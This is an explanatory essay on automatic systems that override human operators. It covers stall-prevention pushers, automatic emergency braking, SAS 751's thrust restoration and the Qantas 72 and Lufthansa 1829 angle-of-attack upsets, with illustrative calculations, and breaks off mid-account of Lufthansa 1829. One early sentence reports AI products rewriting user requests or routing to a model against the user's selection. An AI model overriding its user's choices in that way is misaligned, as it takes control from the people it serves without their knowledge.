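# Hidden and unexpected automatic overrides of human operators, from MCAS to phantom braking

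## What automatic overrides are and how they fail

An automatic override is an action by a machine that changes or replaces what its human operator asked for. For example, on 29 September 2016, a regional jet with 106 people aboard was climbing out of Malmö in southern Sweden when a stall-prevention device pushed the control column forward to lower the nose, although the aircraft was not stalling. The jet was in cloud, about 200 metres above the ground. *Allvarligt tillbud vid Malmö flygplats den 29 september 2016 med flygplanet SE-DSP* (2017), the final report of Sweden's accident investigation authority (SHK), traces the push to a faulty sensor that technicians had installed just before the flight, most likely in combination with turbulence.

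The device, called a stick pusher, is a machine backstop, which means it leaves the human in charge and intervenes only when it detects danger. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars is another. It brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. Overrides also occur where nobody is in danger. Some AI products change a user's request before passing it to the model that answers (prompt rewriting). Some choose which model answers, sometimes against the user's selection (model routing).

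With a backstop, a person does the work and a machine monitors, the reverse of the more familiar arrangement in an autopilot or a self-driving car with a safety driver. People are not very good at monitoring. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, described airline crews who had turned from controllers into supervisors and could no longer diagnose trouble quickly. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the supervisor learns to expect it to work. Complacency does not affect a machine's monitoring, but the machine relies on only a few sensor readings and a rule, and the person it overrides is busy with something else and does not expect it to act.

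### False and missed interventions

A backstop can act when there is no danger to avert, as at Malmö, which is a false intervention. Drivers know false interventions as phantom braking, where the car brakes without an obstacle or any other reason on the road. A backstop can also fail to act on a danger it was meant to avert, which is a missed intervention.

Designers set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before the machine acts, and moving it trades acting too late for acting unnecessarily, or the reverse. For example, a car may brake when its software predicts a collision within some number of seconds. With a short limit, the car waits until a crash is nearly certain, which is sometimes too late. A longer limit lowers the threshold because weaker evidence is enough, so the car brakes in time more often but also brakes in many situations that would have resolved on their own.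 Jones's master's thesis on forward collision warnings, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, gives two reasons why early alerts turn out to be unnecessary: the sensor may have reported a hazard that does not exist, or circumstances may change so that a real hazard is no longer a threat. Better sensing or better prediction can reduce both errors at once.

The share of a backstop's interventions that are justified also depends on how rare real danger is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets one real emergency per 100,000 km, and that its braking system detects 95% of emergencies and brakes falsely once per 50,000 km. Over a million kilometres, the car meets 10 emergencies. On average, the system brakes for 9.5 of them and brakes falsely 20 times, so about 32% of its interventions (9.5 out of 29.5) are justified. With *E* emergencies and *F* false interventions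 per million km and a detection rate *d*, the justified share is *dE* / (*dE* + *F*).

If emergencies become rarer and nothing else changes, the share falls quickly:

| Real emergencies (invented) | Justified interventions per million km | False interventions per million km | Justified share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per 100,000 km | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| One per 200,000 km | 4.75 | 20 | 19% |
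| One per 1,000,000 km | 0.95 | 20 | 4.5% |
| One per 10,000,000 km | 0.095 | 20 | 0.5% |

The braking system is equally good in every row. Better detection would hardly help. In the first row, even if the system caught every emergency, only a third of its interventions would be justified. To raise that share to 90%, the engineers would have to cut false braking to about one event per 950,000 km, one nineteenth of the original rate.

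Lowering the threshold reduces the share of interventions that are justified. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lower threshold raises detection in the first row from 95% to 99% and doubles false interventions to 40 per million km. The justified share drops to about 20%, and the car brakes falsely 50 more times for each additional emergency it catches.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point analytically about warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms represent true collision scenarios, even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. A driver can disregard an alarm, but false braking has already begun by the time the driver can judge it.

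A backstop with a 32% share may still be worthwhile. It averts up to 9.5 crashes but brakes unnecessarily 20 times, and whether that is acceptable depends on what an unneeded braking does, which may be a jolt on an empty road or a collision with the truck behind. A driver in the invented car who feels the brakes come on and assumes that the car is wrong will be right two times out of three. In the remaining third of cases, pressing the accelerator to override the brakes could cause the crash that braking might have prevented.

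### Why an unannounced intervention is hard to diagnose

To respond well, the operator has to work out what the machine is doing and why. Much of the research on this problem comes from airline cockpits. By the late 1980s many people blamed airline accidents on "overautomation". Norman disagreed in a 1990 paper, where he argued that the automatic equipment caused problems because it gave its operators too little feedback.

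One of his cases was a fuel leak that a crew reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1987. Fuel was pouring from one wing of an airliner at 35,000 feet, and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by slowly turning the control wheel to the right. None of the three crew members noticed the wheel at first. Then the second officer saw an odd reading on a fuel gauge. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing, and noticed the turned wheel only while he was away. By the time the second officer reported the leak, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 gradually lost power in its outer right engine, and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

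Norman asked his readers to imagine the same flights with the first officer flying instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automatic either way. But the first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have started looking for a cause. Norman also gave an example in which a silent human partner, rather than a silent machine, caused the same trouble. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer didn't find the captain's silence unusual because this captain hardly ever answered callouts.

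This is a small set of cases to build a general theory on, but in all of them the information was available. The autopilot moved the real control wheel, in plain view. When Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA, the second officer missed the wheel position again, despite having read the accident report. Norman argues that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it, so the job looks finished.

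His autopilots concealed a problem by correcting for it. A backstop that intervenes falsely creates the problem itself, but leaves the operator in much the same position. The vehicle moves, nothing identifies the cause, and the operator has to work out from the movement whether it was a gust, a mechanical failure, their own mistake or an automatic intervention.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots in simulators and through surveys and incident reports. They used the term "automation surprise" for cases where the crew does not expect what the automatic flight system does or fails to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, listed questions pilots ask at such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" They found that crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the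 aircraft's strange behaviour, and seldom from their displays. For instance, the aircraft may fly through an altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then, the crew may have too little time to recover.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Applying this to backstops takes some extrapolation, because most of their evidence concerns the modes of autopilots and flight computers, and most of the incidents ended harmlessly. The extrapolation seems fairly safe, since a backstop is meant to act without an instruction, and if the manufacturer also leaves it out of the manual and gives it no indicator, all three conditions hold. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker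 (2019) still counted these surprises as a significant safety concern. He also wrote that researchers disagreed about whether to look for the explanation in the individual pilot's thinking or in how people and machines jointly make sense of a situation.

Adding more warnings is not an easy fix. Norman complained about the growing number of alarms, and Woods and Sarter thought that a sound played whenever the trim moves may well give the crew too much information. They instead wanted signals when the automation is having trouble, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority, and when it and the pilot are competing for the same control surface.

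### Angle of attack and stabilizer trim

Several of the aircraft cases involve the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon, because when an aircraft sinks with its nose level, the air meets the wing from below. If the angle of attack becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from its upper surface and lift drops. Airliners measure the angle with small vanes on the sides of the forward fuselage that swivel to line up with the airflow. Pilots and automatic systems correct a stall by lowering the nose, so a vane that reads too high can cause an automatic system to push the nose down unnecessarily.

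Pilots raise and lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal tail. On many jets the whole horizontal tail can also tilt. This adjustment, called stabilizer trim, sets the pitch that the aircraft holds without force on the column, so pilots don't have to push or pull all the time. If an automatic system trims the nose down, the pilot has to pull to stay level, and has to keep pulling after the system stops because the tail stays in its new position. A stick pusher has no such lasting effect, because the column is free again when the push ends. MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowers the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX at high angle of attack, works through the trim.

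### Five questions about any override

The same five questions make it possible to compare a stick pusher with a braking system or a chatbot:

1. What does the system sense?
2. What is its authority, meaning the largest effect it can have on the vehicle or output, in one action and in total?
3. Can it repeat or prolong its action?
4. What does the operator learn about it, beforehand and at the time?
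5. What is the override path, the means by which the operator stops or reverses the intervention?

At Malmö the pusher took its readings from two vanes, and SHK describes a design in which one broken vane should not be able to cause a push. Each of the system's two channels needed a high reading from both vanes, 17 degrees from one and 25 from the other at that day's flap setting. This is a simple form of sensor voting, which means comparing several sensors that measure the same thing and rejecting or outvoting the one that disagrees. The faulty left vane met one of the two conditions in each channel, but the healthy right vane should not have met the other, since the manufacturer calculated that the true angle may have been about 16 degrees.

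But the designers had also made the pusher act earlier in a fast-developing stall. For every degree per second by which the angle rose faster than about 1.5 degrees per second, the 25-degree limit dropped by 1.3 degrees, with no minimum. A rate of 8.5 degrees per second lowered the limit to 16 degrees, and turbulence can produce that rate by moving a vane 0.85 degrees in a tenth of a second. In a ground test, the investigators fixed the left vane at 45 degrees and moved the right one slightly and quickly, and the pusher fired. They could not entirely rule out another fault. A plausibility check, which tests whether a sensor reading is believable before the system acts on it, might have rejected the left vane's readings, because its recorded angle never fell below 42 degrees during the flight.

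A pilot could overpower the pusher, but the aircraft still stopped climbing at about 220 metres, and the first officer asked the captain to help hold the column back. The system needed high readings from both vanes to start pushing, but from only one to continue. It would stop only when both vanes read three degrees below the 17-degree warning level, which the left vane was never going to do. Other systems stop and start again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an aviation safety database, lists four successive nose-down movements before the crash of a 737 MAX whose MCAS was receiving one wrong angle-of-attack signal.

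The Malmö crew knew more than most crews in such a situation. The column had been shaking since lift-off, which normally warns of a stall, but they immediately dismissed the warning as false because speed and attitude were right and they knew about the new sensor. A fault light came on for channel 1. The captain pressed the button beside it, which disabled that channel, and had the impression that nothing happened. Channel 2 showed no fault, but it was the channel that responded when the investigators reproduced the push.

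To stop a false push, pilots had to press the buttons for both channels. They were supposed to do this from memory, but these two did it only when they reached that line of the emergency checklist. SHK thought this was probably because the captain had already dealt with channel 1 and had no indication of anything wrong with channel 2, so pressing both did not seem natural. Simulator training did not normally cover faults in the stall warning system. After the incident, the airline put a separate list of memory actions on board and added the event to its recurrent training.

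## SAS flight 751: a thrust function the pilots did not know about

On 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS) jet lost both engines just after take-off from Stockholm, partly because of an automatic function called Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR). The Malmö pilots knew that their jet had a stick pusher, but nobody at SAS knew about ATR. It moved both throttles forward while one engine was already malfunctioning, and kept doing so after the captain pulled that engine's throttle back.

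The fullest account of the flight is SHK's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), which reproduces the recorded throttle positions almost second by second. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-81, had arrived from Zurich the evening before with very cold fuel in its wings and stood outdoors overnight in rain and snow. Clear ice, which is hard to see, formed on the wings above the cold tanks. A technician noticed ice during the night, but SAS had no rule requiring him to tell the morning shift. In the morning a mechanic climbed a ladder, put one knee on the left wing and felt the front of it with his hand. He found slush but no ice, because the ice lay further back than he could reach. Because he had found no ice, he did not check again after the de-icing.

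At lift-off the wings flexed and the ice came loose. The MD-81's engines are on the rear fuselage, behind the wings, and both sucked in ice that dented several fan blades. A damaged fan disturbs the air entering the compressor. At high power, the compressor may then be unable to hold back the pressure in the combustion section behind it, and air suddenly shoots forward with a bang. This is called an engine surge or compressor stall. Repeated surges normally stop if the pilot reduces power enough, but more power keeps them going and makes them more violent.

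### How Automatic Thrust Restoration worked

Some airlines reduce thrust soon after take-off to limit noise. According to *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, these cutbacks were often so large that an aircraft could begin to descend if one engine failed and nobody restored thrust on the other. McDonnell Douglas developed ATR to restore thrust automatically and give the crew one less task at a busy moment. After certification in March 1983, it became standard equipment on the type, even for airlines such as SAS that did not use the noise procedure.

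ATR acted through the autothrottle, which moves the throttle levers for the pilots. During the take-off run, the autothrottle stops moving the levers at 60 knots, a state called "clamp". ATR could end the clamp. It armed automatically once the aircraft was more than 350 feet (about 107 metres) above the ground, provided that the flight director, which shows the pilots what attitude to fly, was in take-off mode and both engines were below go-around thrust. Go-around thrust, the setting for climbing away from an abandoned landing, is normally higher than the reduced thrust SAS used for take-off.

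Once armed, ATR compared the fan speeds and engine pressure ratios (outlet pressure divided by inlet pressure, which indicates thrust) of the two engines. If the pressure ratios differed by 0.25 or more, and the fan speeds differed by 7% or more in the same direction, ATR treated the weaker engine as failed. It then released the clamp and selected go-around thrust, and the autothrottle pushed the levers forward until one engine reached that target. The target rose with speed and altitude, so the levers kept advancing during a climb.

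The autothrottle moved both thrust levers through a single clutch, so ATR could not add thrust on the good engine without also opening the throttle of the bad one. The FAA explains that the designers accepted this because they assumed that moving the throttle of a failed engine would do no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an engine that has stopped, but a surging engine is still burning fuel. During a surge, its pressure ratio and fan speed can drop far enough to look like a failure. SHK concluded that when the FAA approved the system, it had not foreseen that a surge could trigger ATR.

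### From the first surge to the crash

The captain began to raise the nose for take-off at 08:47:07. The times below count from that moment.

| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | The right engine surges for the first time, at 343 m and in cloud |
| 26 | The autothrottle changes from clamp to go-around mode |
| 35 | Both throttle levers start to move forward |
| 43 | The captain pulls the right lever partly back |
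| 64 | The left engine surges for the first time |
| 76 | The right engine stops delivering thrust |
| 78 | The left engine stops delivering thrust |
| 91 | The fire warning for the left engine comes on |
| 247 | The aircraft hits the ground |

At the first surge the pressure ratios were 1.943 and 1.657, a difference of 0.286, and the fan speeds were 97.9% and 78.5%. Both differences exceeded ATR's limits, though the difference in pressure ratios did so only slightly. Given ATR's purpose, this was a false intervention, because the crew had made no noise cutback to undo and the right engine had not failed. That engine kept delivering thrust, with interruptions, for another 51 seconds.

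The cockpit had no lamp or sound for ATR. A pilot who knew what to look for could have seen a small display change from "CLMP" to "EPR G/A", and the light on the thrust panel move from the take-off button to the go-around button. The levers also moved in plain view, like the control wheel in Norman's fuel-leak case. Neither pilot noticed any of these changes. The captain was flying by hand in cloud, the aircraft was jerking as though someone kept braking hard, and the engine readings changed too fast for him to read. An SAS captain travelling in uniform in the second row, Per Holmberg, compared the sound of the surge to a cannon firing (Holmberg, 2012). Through the open cockpit door he saw many warnings but had the impression that nothing was happening between the two pilots.

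At about the moment the levers began to move, the first officer said, correctly, that he thought the problem was a compressor stall. Eight seconds later the captain pulled the right lever back by about 10% of its full travel, or some 6 degrees. ATR had already pushed it forward by about 7%, so it ended up only about 3% behind its clamped position. When the captain let go, it started forward again. The lever had been at about 70% of its travel when the surging began. By the time the left engine surged, 21 seconds after the captain's correction, the right lever was at 84% and the left at 89%.

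The pilots could have overridden the autothrottle simply by holding the levers back against it, or disconnected it at once with a switch on either lever. The SAS checklist for engine surging began with switching the autothrottle off, which would have stopped ATR even if the crew had never heard of it. But SAS did not require its pilots to know this step from memory and had given them no simulator training on surges. About 22 seconds after the first surge, the first officer seems to have asked the captain about the checklist. He took it out, but nobody consulted it. In a simulator trial, reaching its first item took about as long as the engines had lasted on the actual flight.

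To explain why the captain did not keep pulling the lever back, SHK points to the Kegworth accident of 1989, in which the crew of a Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine. After that accident, SAS told its pilots not to act in haste when an engine malfunctioned. Trouble in one engine should not normally affect the other, so the crew of flight 751 had no reason to expect anything worse than the loss of the right engine. They did not realise that the left engine was surging until it had failed.

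As power rose, the surges broke up a ring of fixed vanes at the front of each engine's compressor. The fragments wrecked the rest of the compressor, and searchers later found about 500 engine parts under the flight path. The left engine surged at higher power and lasted only 14 seconds, against 51 for the right. Another automatic function, the Automatic Reserve Thrust System, may have shortened the left engine's life slightly. It increases the fuel flow to both engines when one loses thrust, and it probably activated about a second before the right engine failed completely.

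The aircraft reached just over 1,000 metres and then had to glide. The first officer put out a fire in the left engine. The captain from row 2 came forward to help, started the auxiliary power unit and later extended the flaps. The aircraft came out of the cloud at 250 to 300 metres, and the flight's captain picked a field roughly ahead, near Gottröra. Trees tore off most of the right wing. The tail struck first, and the aircraft slid about 110 metres and broke into three pieces without catching fire. All 129 people on board survived, 8 with serious injuries and 84 with slight ones. One passenger had a disabling back injury.

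### Who should have known about ATR

McDonnell Douglas had described ATR in two manuals, whereas Boeing later left MCAS out of its pilot manuals. The description was under "Manual Thrust Cutback Procedures for Noise Abatement" in the FAA-approved flight manual and under "Select Flight Director/Autopilot Takeoff Mode" in the manufacturer's operating manual for crews. An airline that didn't use noise cutbacks could easily have skipped the first section, and neither heading would have helped someone looking up what happens when an engine surges. The name Automatic Thrust Restoration did not appear in the manuals until 1992. McDonnell Douglas had also left the function out of its internal manual for delivery test flights.

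SAS's adapted edition of the operating manual did not mention ATR, and its pilot training did not cover it. SHK held the airline responsible because every operator has a duty to know the manufacturer's manuals. It said a sufficiently careful reading should have led SAS to notice the function and train its pilots on it, even though the airline did not need the procedure that ATR was designed for. The investigators called the pilots' ignorance of ATR "a serious deficiency in flight safety" and added that the function came on without a special indication and in a way that pilots could miss.

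The investigators also criticized the manufacturer and the regulator. They found it remarkable that the FAA-approved manual did not cover surging during take-off, and that neither the manufacturer nor SAS had included memory items for surges in their checklists. They noted that the pilots had not used the checklist, but attributed the pilots' inadequate response to a lack of training and the speed of events.

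Thomas Haueter of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the American representative on the investigation, disagreed. In a letter that SHK printed as an appendix, he argued that the crew's actions had contributed to the accident. The first officer had recognised the surge, as had two SAS pilots in the cabin, and every jet pilot knows that the right response is to reduce power on the surging engine. Haueter also thought that SAS should have known about ATR, since the documents it received with the aircraft described it. The Swedish investigators held a similar view on that point.

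Haueter's criticism of the crew has some merit. The captain reduced power only slightly and only once, although the bangs continued. But ATR had already increased power by most of the amount he removed, and it reversed the rest of his reduction within seconds. As far as he knew, he had tried pulling the lever back, so he could easily have concluded that it did not help.

### Would knowing about ATR have saved the aircraft?

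SHK named the ice, and the SAS routines that failed to remove it, as the cause of the accident. It listed the lack of training on surges and the thrust increase by ATR as contributory causes. The surge that ATR reacted to would not have happened without the ice.

The ice alone would not necessarily have brought the aircraft down. Another SAS MD-81 left Stockholm 18 minutes later, after the same people had de-iced it under a different mechanic. It landed safely in Oslo with clear ice still covering about 20% of one wing and 30% of the other. Engineers found soft dents in five fan blades of its left engine. The aircraft that crashed had soft dents in eight fan blades of its left engine and seven of its right. These counts allow only a rough comparison, because damage near the blade tips matters most.

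The investigators thought the ice damage to the crashed aircraft's right engine was probably not bad enough to keep it surging if the crew had reduced its power sufficiently. They thought the left engine would probably never have surged if its thrust had stayed where it was. If both conditions had been met, probably neither engine would have failed, and the crew could have returned to Stockholm. So ATR seems to have turned a problem in one engine into the loss of both. However, if the right engine had failed anyway, the reserve thrust system would still have increased the fuel flow to the damaged left engine.

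The investigators made a weaker claim about knowledge of ATR. They wrote that pilots who had known about it would have had "more chance of noticing" the change of mode and would have been better prepared to act. Those pilots would still have had less than a minute, in a shaking cockpit, to connect a small change on a display with the bangs from the back. Even if the captain had first stopped ATR, his 10% reduction might have been too small to end the surging. SHK could not establish whether the same reduction from the clamped position would have been enough.

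In April 1992 the FAA ordered that the flight manual warn pilots that a surge could activate ATR. The manual also had to tell pilots facing a surge during take-off to disconnect the autothrottle first, then reduce thrust on the affected engine, and shut it down if the surging continued. SAS added a description of ATR to its own manual. The Swedish investigators also wanted a way to switch ATR off, so that airlines that never made noise cutbacks would not have to fly with it active.

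## Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829: when sensor checks accepted wrong data

In 2008 and 2014, automatic systems on two Airbus flights acted on wrong readings and pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands, whereas the engine readings that triggered ATR on flight 751 were accurate. Both Airbus aircraft carried three angle-of-attack sensors and software that compared them to reject a faulty one. On Qantas flight 72, errors from a single unit got past the comparison because of their timing. On Lufthansa flight 1829, two sensors froze at nearly the same angle, and the software rejected the third, which still worked.

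### Why a high reading lowers the nose

Airbus pilots fly with a sidestick that sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore limit the pilot's commands. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) explains one of these limits, the high angle-of-attack protection, in its *Interim Report* (2015) on the Lufthansa flight. The protection becomes active when the angle of attack passes a value called alpha prot. The stick's position then sets a target angle of attack, from alpha prot when the pilot releases the stick to alpha max, the largest angle the computers allow, when the pilot pulls it fully back. If the measured angle is higher than the target, the computers lower the nose.

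When the angle-of-attack readings are correct, this protection keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft even by pulling back as hard as possible. If they are too high, though, the aircraft descends even while the pilot pulls back. The Malmö pilots could overpower their stick pusher, but an Airbus pilot cannot override the protection by pulling harder, because the pull is only one of the inputs the flight computers use to calculate how to move the control surfaces.

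Pilots can override the protection indirectly by switching off air data units, which pass the sensor readings to the computers. This forces the computers from "normal law", the mode that includes the protection, into "alternate law", which lacks it. The computers also make this change automatically after certain failures.

### Voting with three sensors

Each angle-of-attack sensor has its own air data unit. A simple form of sensor voting takes the middle of the three readings (the median) and rejects any reading that differs from it by more than a set amount. In this invented example the true angle is 3° and the permitted difference is 2°:

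| Situation | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Median | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor fails | 12.0° | 3.1° | 2.9° | 3.1° | A |
| Two fail in opposite directions | 12.0° | −5.0° | 2.9° | 2.9° | A and B |
| Two fail alike | 6.0° | 6.2° | 2.9° | 6.0° | C |

In the last row, the computers would keep using an average of 6.1°, about twice the true angle, after rejecting the only reading that contradicted it. Three sensors are still better than two, because comparing two, as the redesigned 737 MAX does, can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

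The protection that voting gives depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any flight hour. If failures are independent, a given pair has a 1 in 10 billion chance of failing in the same hour. With three possible pairs, a double failure happens about once in 3.3 billion hours, and the two sensors would still have to give similar wrong readings to outvote the third. But if water or ice jams two sensors together once every 10 million hours, double failures are over 300 times as common. Adding sensors of the same type helps little, because the same water can get into all of them.

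### The A330's 1.2-second hold

The A330's flight computers used the median of the three sensor readings for most measurements. They couldn't easily do this for angle of attack, because sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too.

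Airbus had a problem of this kind in December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares most of its systems with the A330. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes it in its final report on Qantas 72, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). Sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the software, which Airbus had carried over from the smaller A320, rejected sensor 1, which was correct.

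Airbus redesigned the software before the aircraft entered service. The new version used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and compared all three readings with their median 25 times a second. If a reading stayed too far from the median for more than 1 second, the computers rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight, without telling the crew. Meanwhile, as soon as a reading from sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far, the computers ignored both current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

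The computers would reject a sensor with a lasting fault before the 1.2-second hold on the old value ended, and a brief fault would normally be over by then. So when the hold ended, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without first checking it against the median. They also skipped a limit that normally kept the value from changing too fast. Airbus wanted a fresh reading at that point because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could fly on an old value during a manoeuvre.

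This left a gap for a second brief error that happened to be present when the hold ended. Airbus later reproduced the first nose-down movement of Qantas 72 in a simulation with these values:

| Time from start of first spike | Reading from unit 1 | Reading from unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
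| Under 1 s | Normal again | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| 1.6 s | Normal again | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted the full second needed for rejection. Averaging the 50.6° reading with a healthy one also kept the combined value below 30°, the threshold above which the computers would have changed to alternate law and dropped the angle-of-attack protection. A spike of 58° would have pushed the average past that threshold and caused a gentler movement than the 50.6° spike did.

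### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. At 12:40:26 local time, air data unit 1 began sending brief wrong values for every measurement it supplied, including airspeed and altitude. Its processor was probably labelling the value of one measurement as another, though the ATSB never established what started this. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds. The captain took over as stall and overspeed warnings sounded and the readings on his display fluctuated.

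The nose dropped at 12:42:27. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but according to the simulations, this had no influence on pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° below the horizon and lost 690 feet (210 metres) in 23 seconds before climbing back. At 12:45:08 the nose dropped again, to about 3.5° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 400 feet (120 metres) in 15 seconds. In the simulations, the captain's stick had no influence on pitch for about 2.8 seconds during this second drop.

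These drops were small for an airliner in cruise, but they were so abrupt that they threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 people seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first drop.

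Two functions had combined to move the elevators 10° nose-down, out of a possible 15°. The angle-of-attack protection contributed 4°, and the other 6° came from a function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack. This was close to the most they could command together. They could do less near the ground because the second function worked only above 0.65 times the speed of sound, and below 500 feet the protection needed two seconds of high readings. A single unit could not supply high readings for that long, because the computers would reject it after one second.

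The false intervention could not repeat indefinitely because each flight computer calculates its commands in two channels that check each other. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the spikes made their results differ, and one computer after another registered a fault. During the second drop, the aircraft ran out of computers that could run normal law and went into alternate law for the rest of the flight.

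The crew could have prevented both drops by switching off the air data part of unit 1, but nothing pointed them to that switch. The early fault message concerned only the unit's other part, which handles motion and position, and no message suggested a threat to the flight controls. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect most crews to find the right switch within two minutes. On another Qantas A330 in December 2008, pilots who had a new Airbus procedure dealt with the same fault in 28 seconds, and the nose never dropped.

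### Why nobody had found the gap

Airbus's safety assessment had already listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and classed it as hazardous, the second most severe category. But the engineers identified only one way for a wrong angle of attack to cause it, which was for two air data units to be wrong at the same time, and they calculated the probability of that as less than one in a billion per flight hour. They also considered spikes from one unit, but concluded that the software could handle any fault in a single unit.

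That conclusion was nearly correct. The software could handle a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, a reading that drifted away, and a single spike of any length. It also filtered out almost all the spikes on flight 72. In September 2006 the same unit on the same aircraft had produced spikes for about 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path, presumably because no two of them had the necessary spacing.

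Airbus told the investigators that testing every combination of inputs to such a complex system was not practical. It knew spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight, and the supplier of the air data unit had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. The ATSB accepted much of this and thought nobody would realistically have tested two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem.

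However, the ATSB thought the engineers could probably have found the flaw on paper by working through all types of input in each of the algorithm's modes, and especially at the transitions between them. That would be a huge job for an entire flight control system, but this was a change to one small part of it. The criticism seems fair, because Airbus had chosen the 1.2 seconds itself. An engineer could have asked what would happen if the reading was wrong at that exact moment, even without knowing how an air data unit might produce such an error.

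The A330 and A340 had flown over 28 million hours by the end of 2009, and this was the only known case. That rate is within the certification limit for a hazardous failure but well above Airbus's own target of one per billion hours, although a single event is a weak basis for estimating a rate.

Airbus removed the hold. The new software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it adds consistency checks and monitors each reading for oscillation. If a reading keeps jumping, the computers reject its air data unit for the rest of the flight. Qantas had the first version on all its A330s by November 2009.

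### Lufthansa 1829

The A320 family never had the 1.2-second hold, so the spikes would not have affected it significantly. But its computers also calculated the angle of attack from sensors 1 and 2 as long as both passed the comparison. On 5 November 2014 an A321, a longer version of the A320, took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people on board. About eight minutes later, at 19,500 feet and −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 froze. The flight recorder shows them at 4.2° and 4.6°, while Airbus's analysis gives about 4.5°.

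4.5° was a normal reading. Both vanes had probably been reading correctly when they stuck, which would explain why they agreed so well. But the limit, alpha prot, falls as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises, so as the aircraft climbed and accelerated, the limit dropped to the stuck reading.

Just after 08:03 the captain noticed that the band marking the protection on his speed scale was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb to gain speed. This would have been sensible if the aircraft had been too slow, but with the sensors frozen, the higher Mach number made matters worse by lowering alpha prot. By the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot at 08:03:52, alpha prot had fallen to 4.2°, and the angle of attack the computers were using was 0.3° above it. The protection allows a margin of one degree above alpha prot only while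 the autopilot is on, so disengaging it set off the false intervention.

He had also pushed the stick forward briefly, and the nose then kept dropping. Over 15 seconds he pulled back as far as three-quarters of the stick's travel, but the aircraft still pitched from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below and was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, he remarked that the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over and pulled fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet. It had lost nearly 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) in a descent that the BFU puts at about one minute. Stable level flight resumed 88 seconds after the autopilot went off.

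About a minute into the descent, at 08:04:54, the computers rejected air data unit 3, the one with the working sensor. They had been using its reading only to detect a fault in one of the other two sensors, not to determine the angle of attack. Because those two agreed with each other, the computers treated sensor 3 as the faulty one.

### Getting rid of the protection

The intervention continued after the aircraft levelled off. The captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold altitude. He couldn't trim the force away, because the protection also limits how far the tail can trim nose-up. The crew couldn't re-engage the autopilot, and they found no procedure for their situation in the quick reference handbook. They reset two of the flight computers, one after the other, but this made no difference.

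The crew then exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. An onboard fault message pointed to sensor 3. The technicians suggested checking the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, but this changed nothing because the computers had already rejected it, so they switched it back on. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The technicians had received all three readings in an automatic message at 08:11, seven minutes after the descent began.

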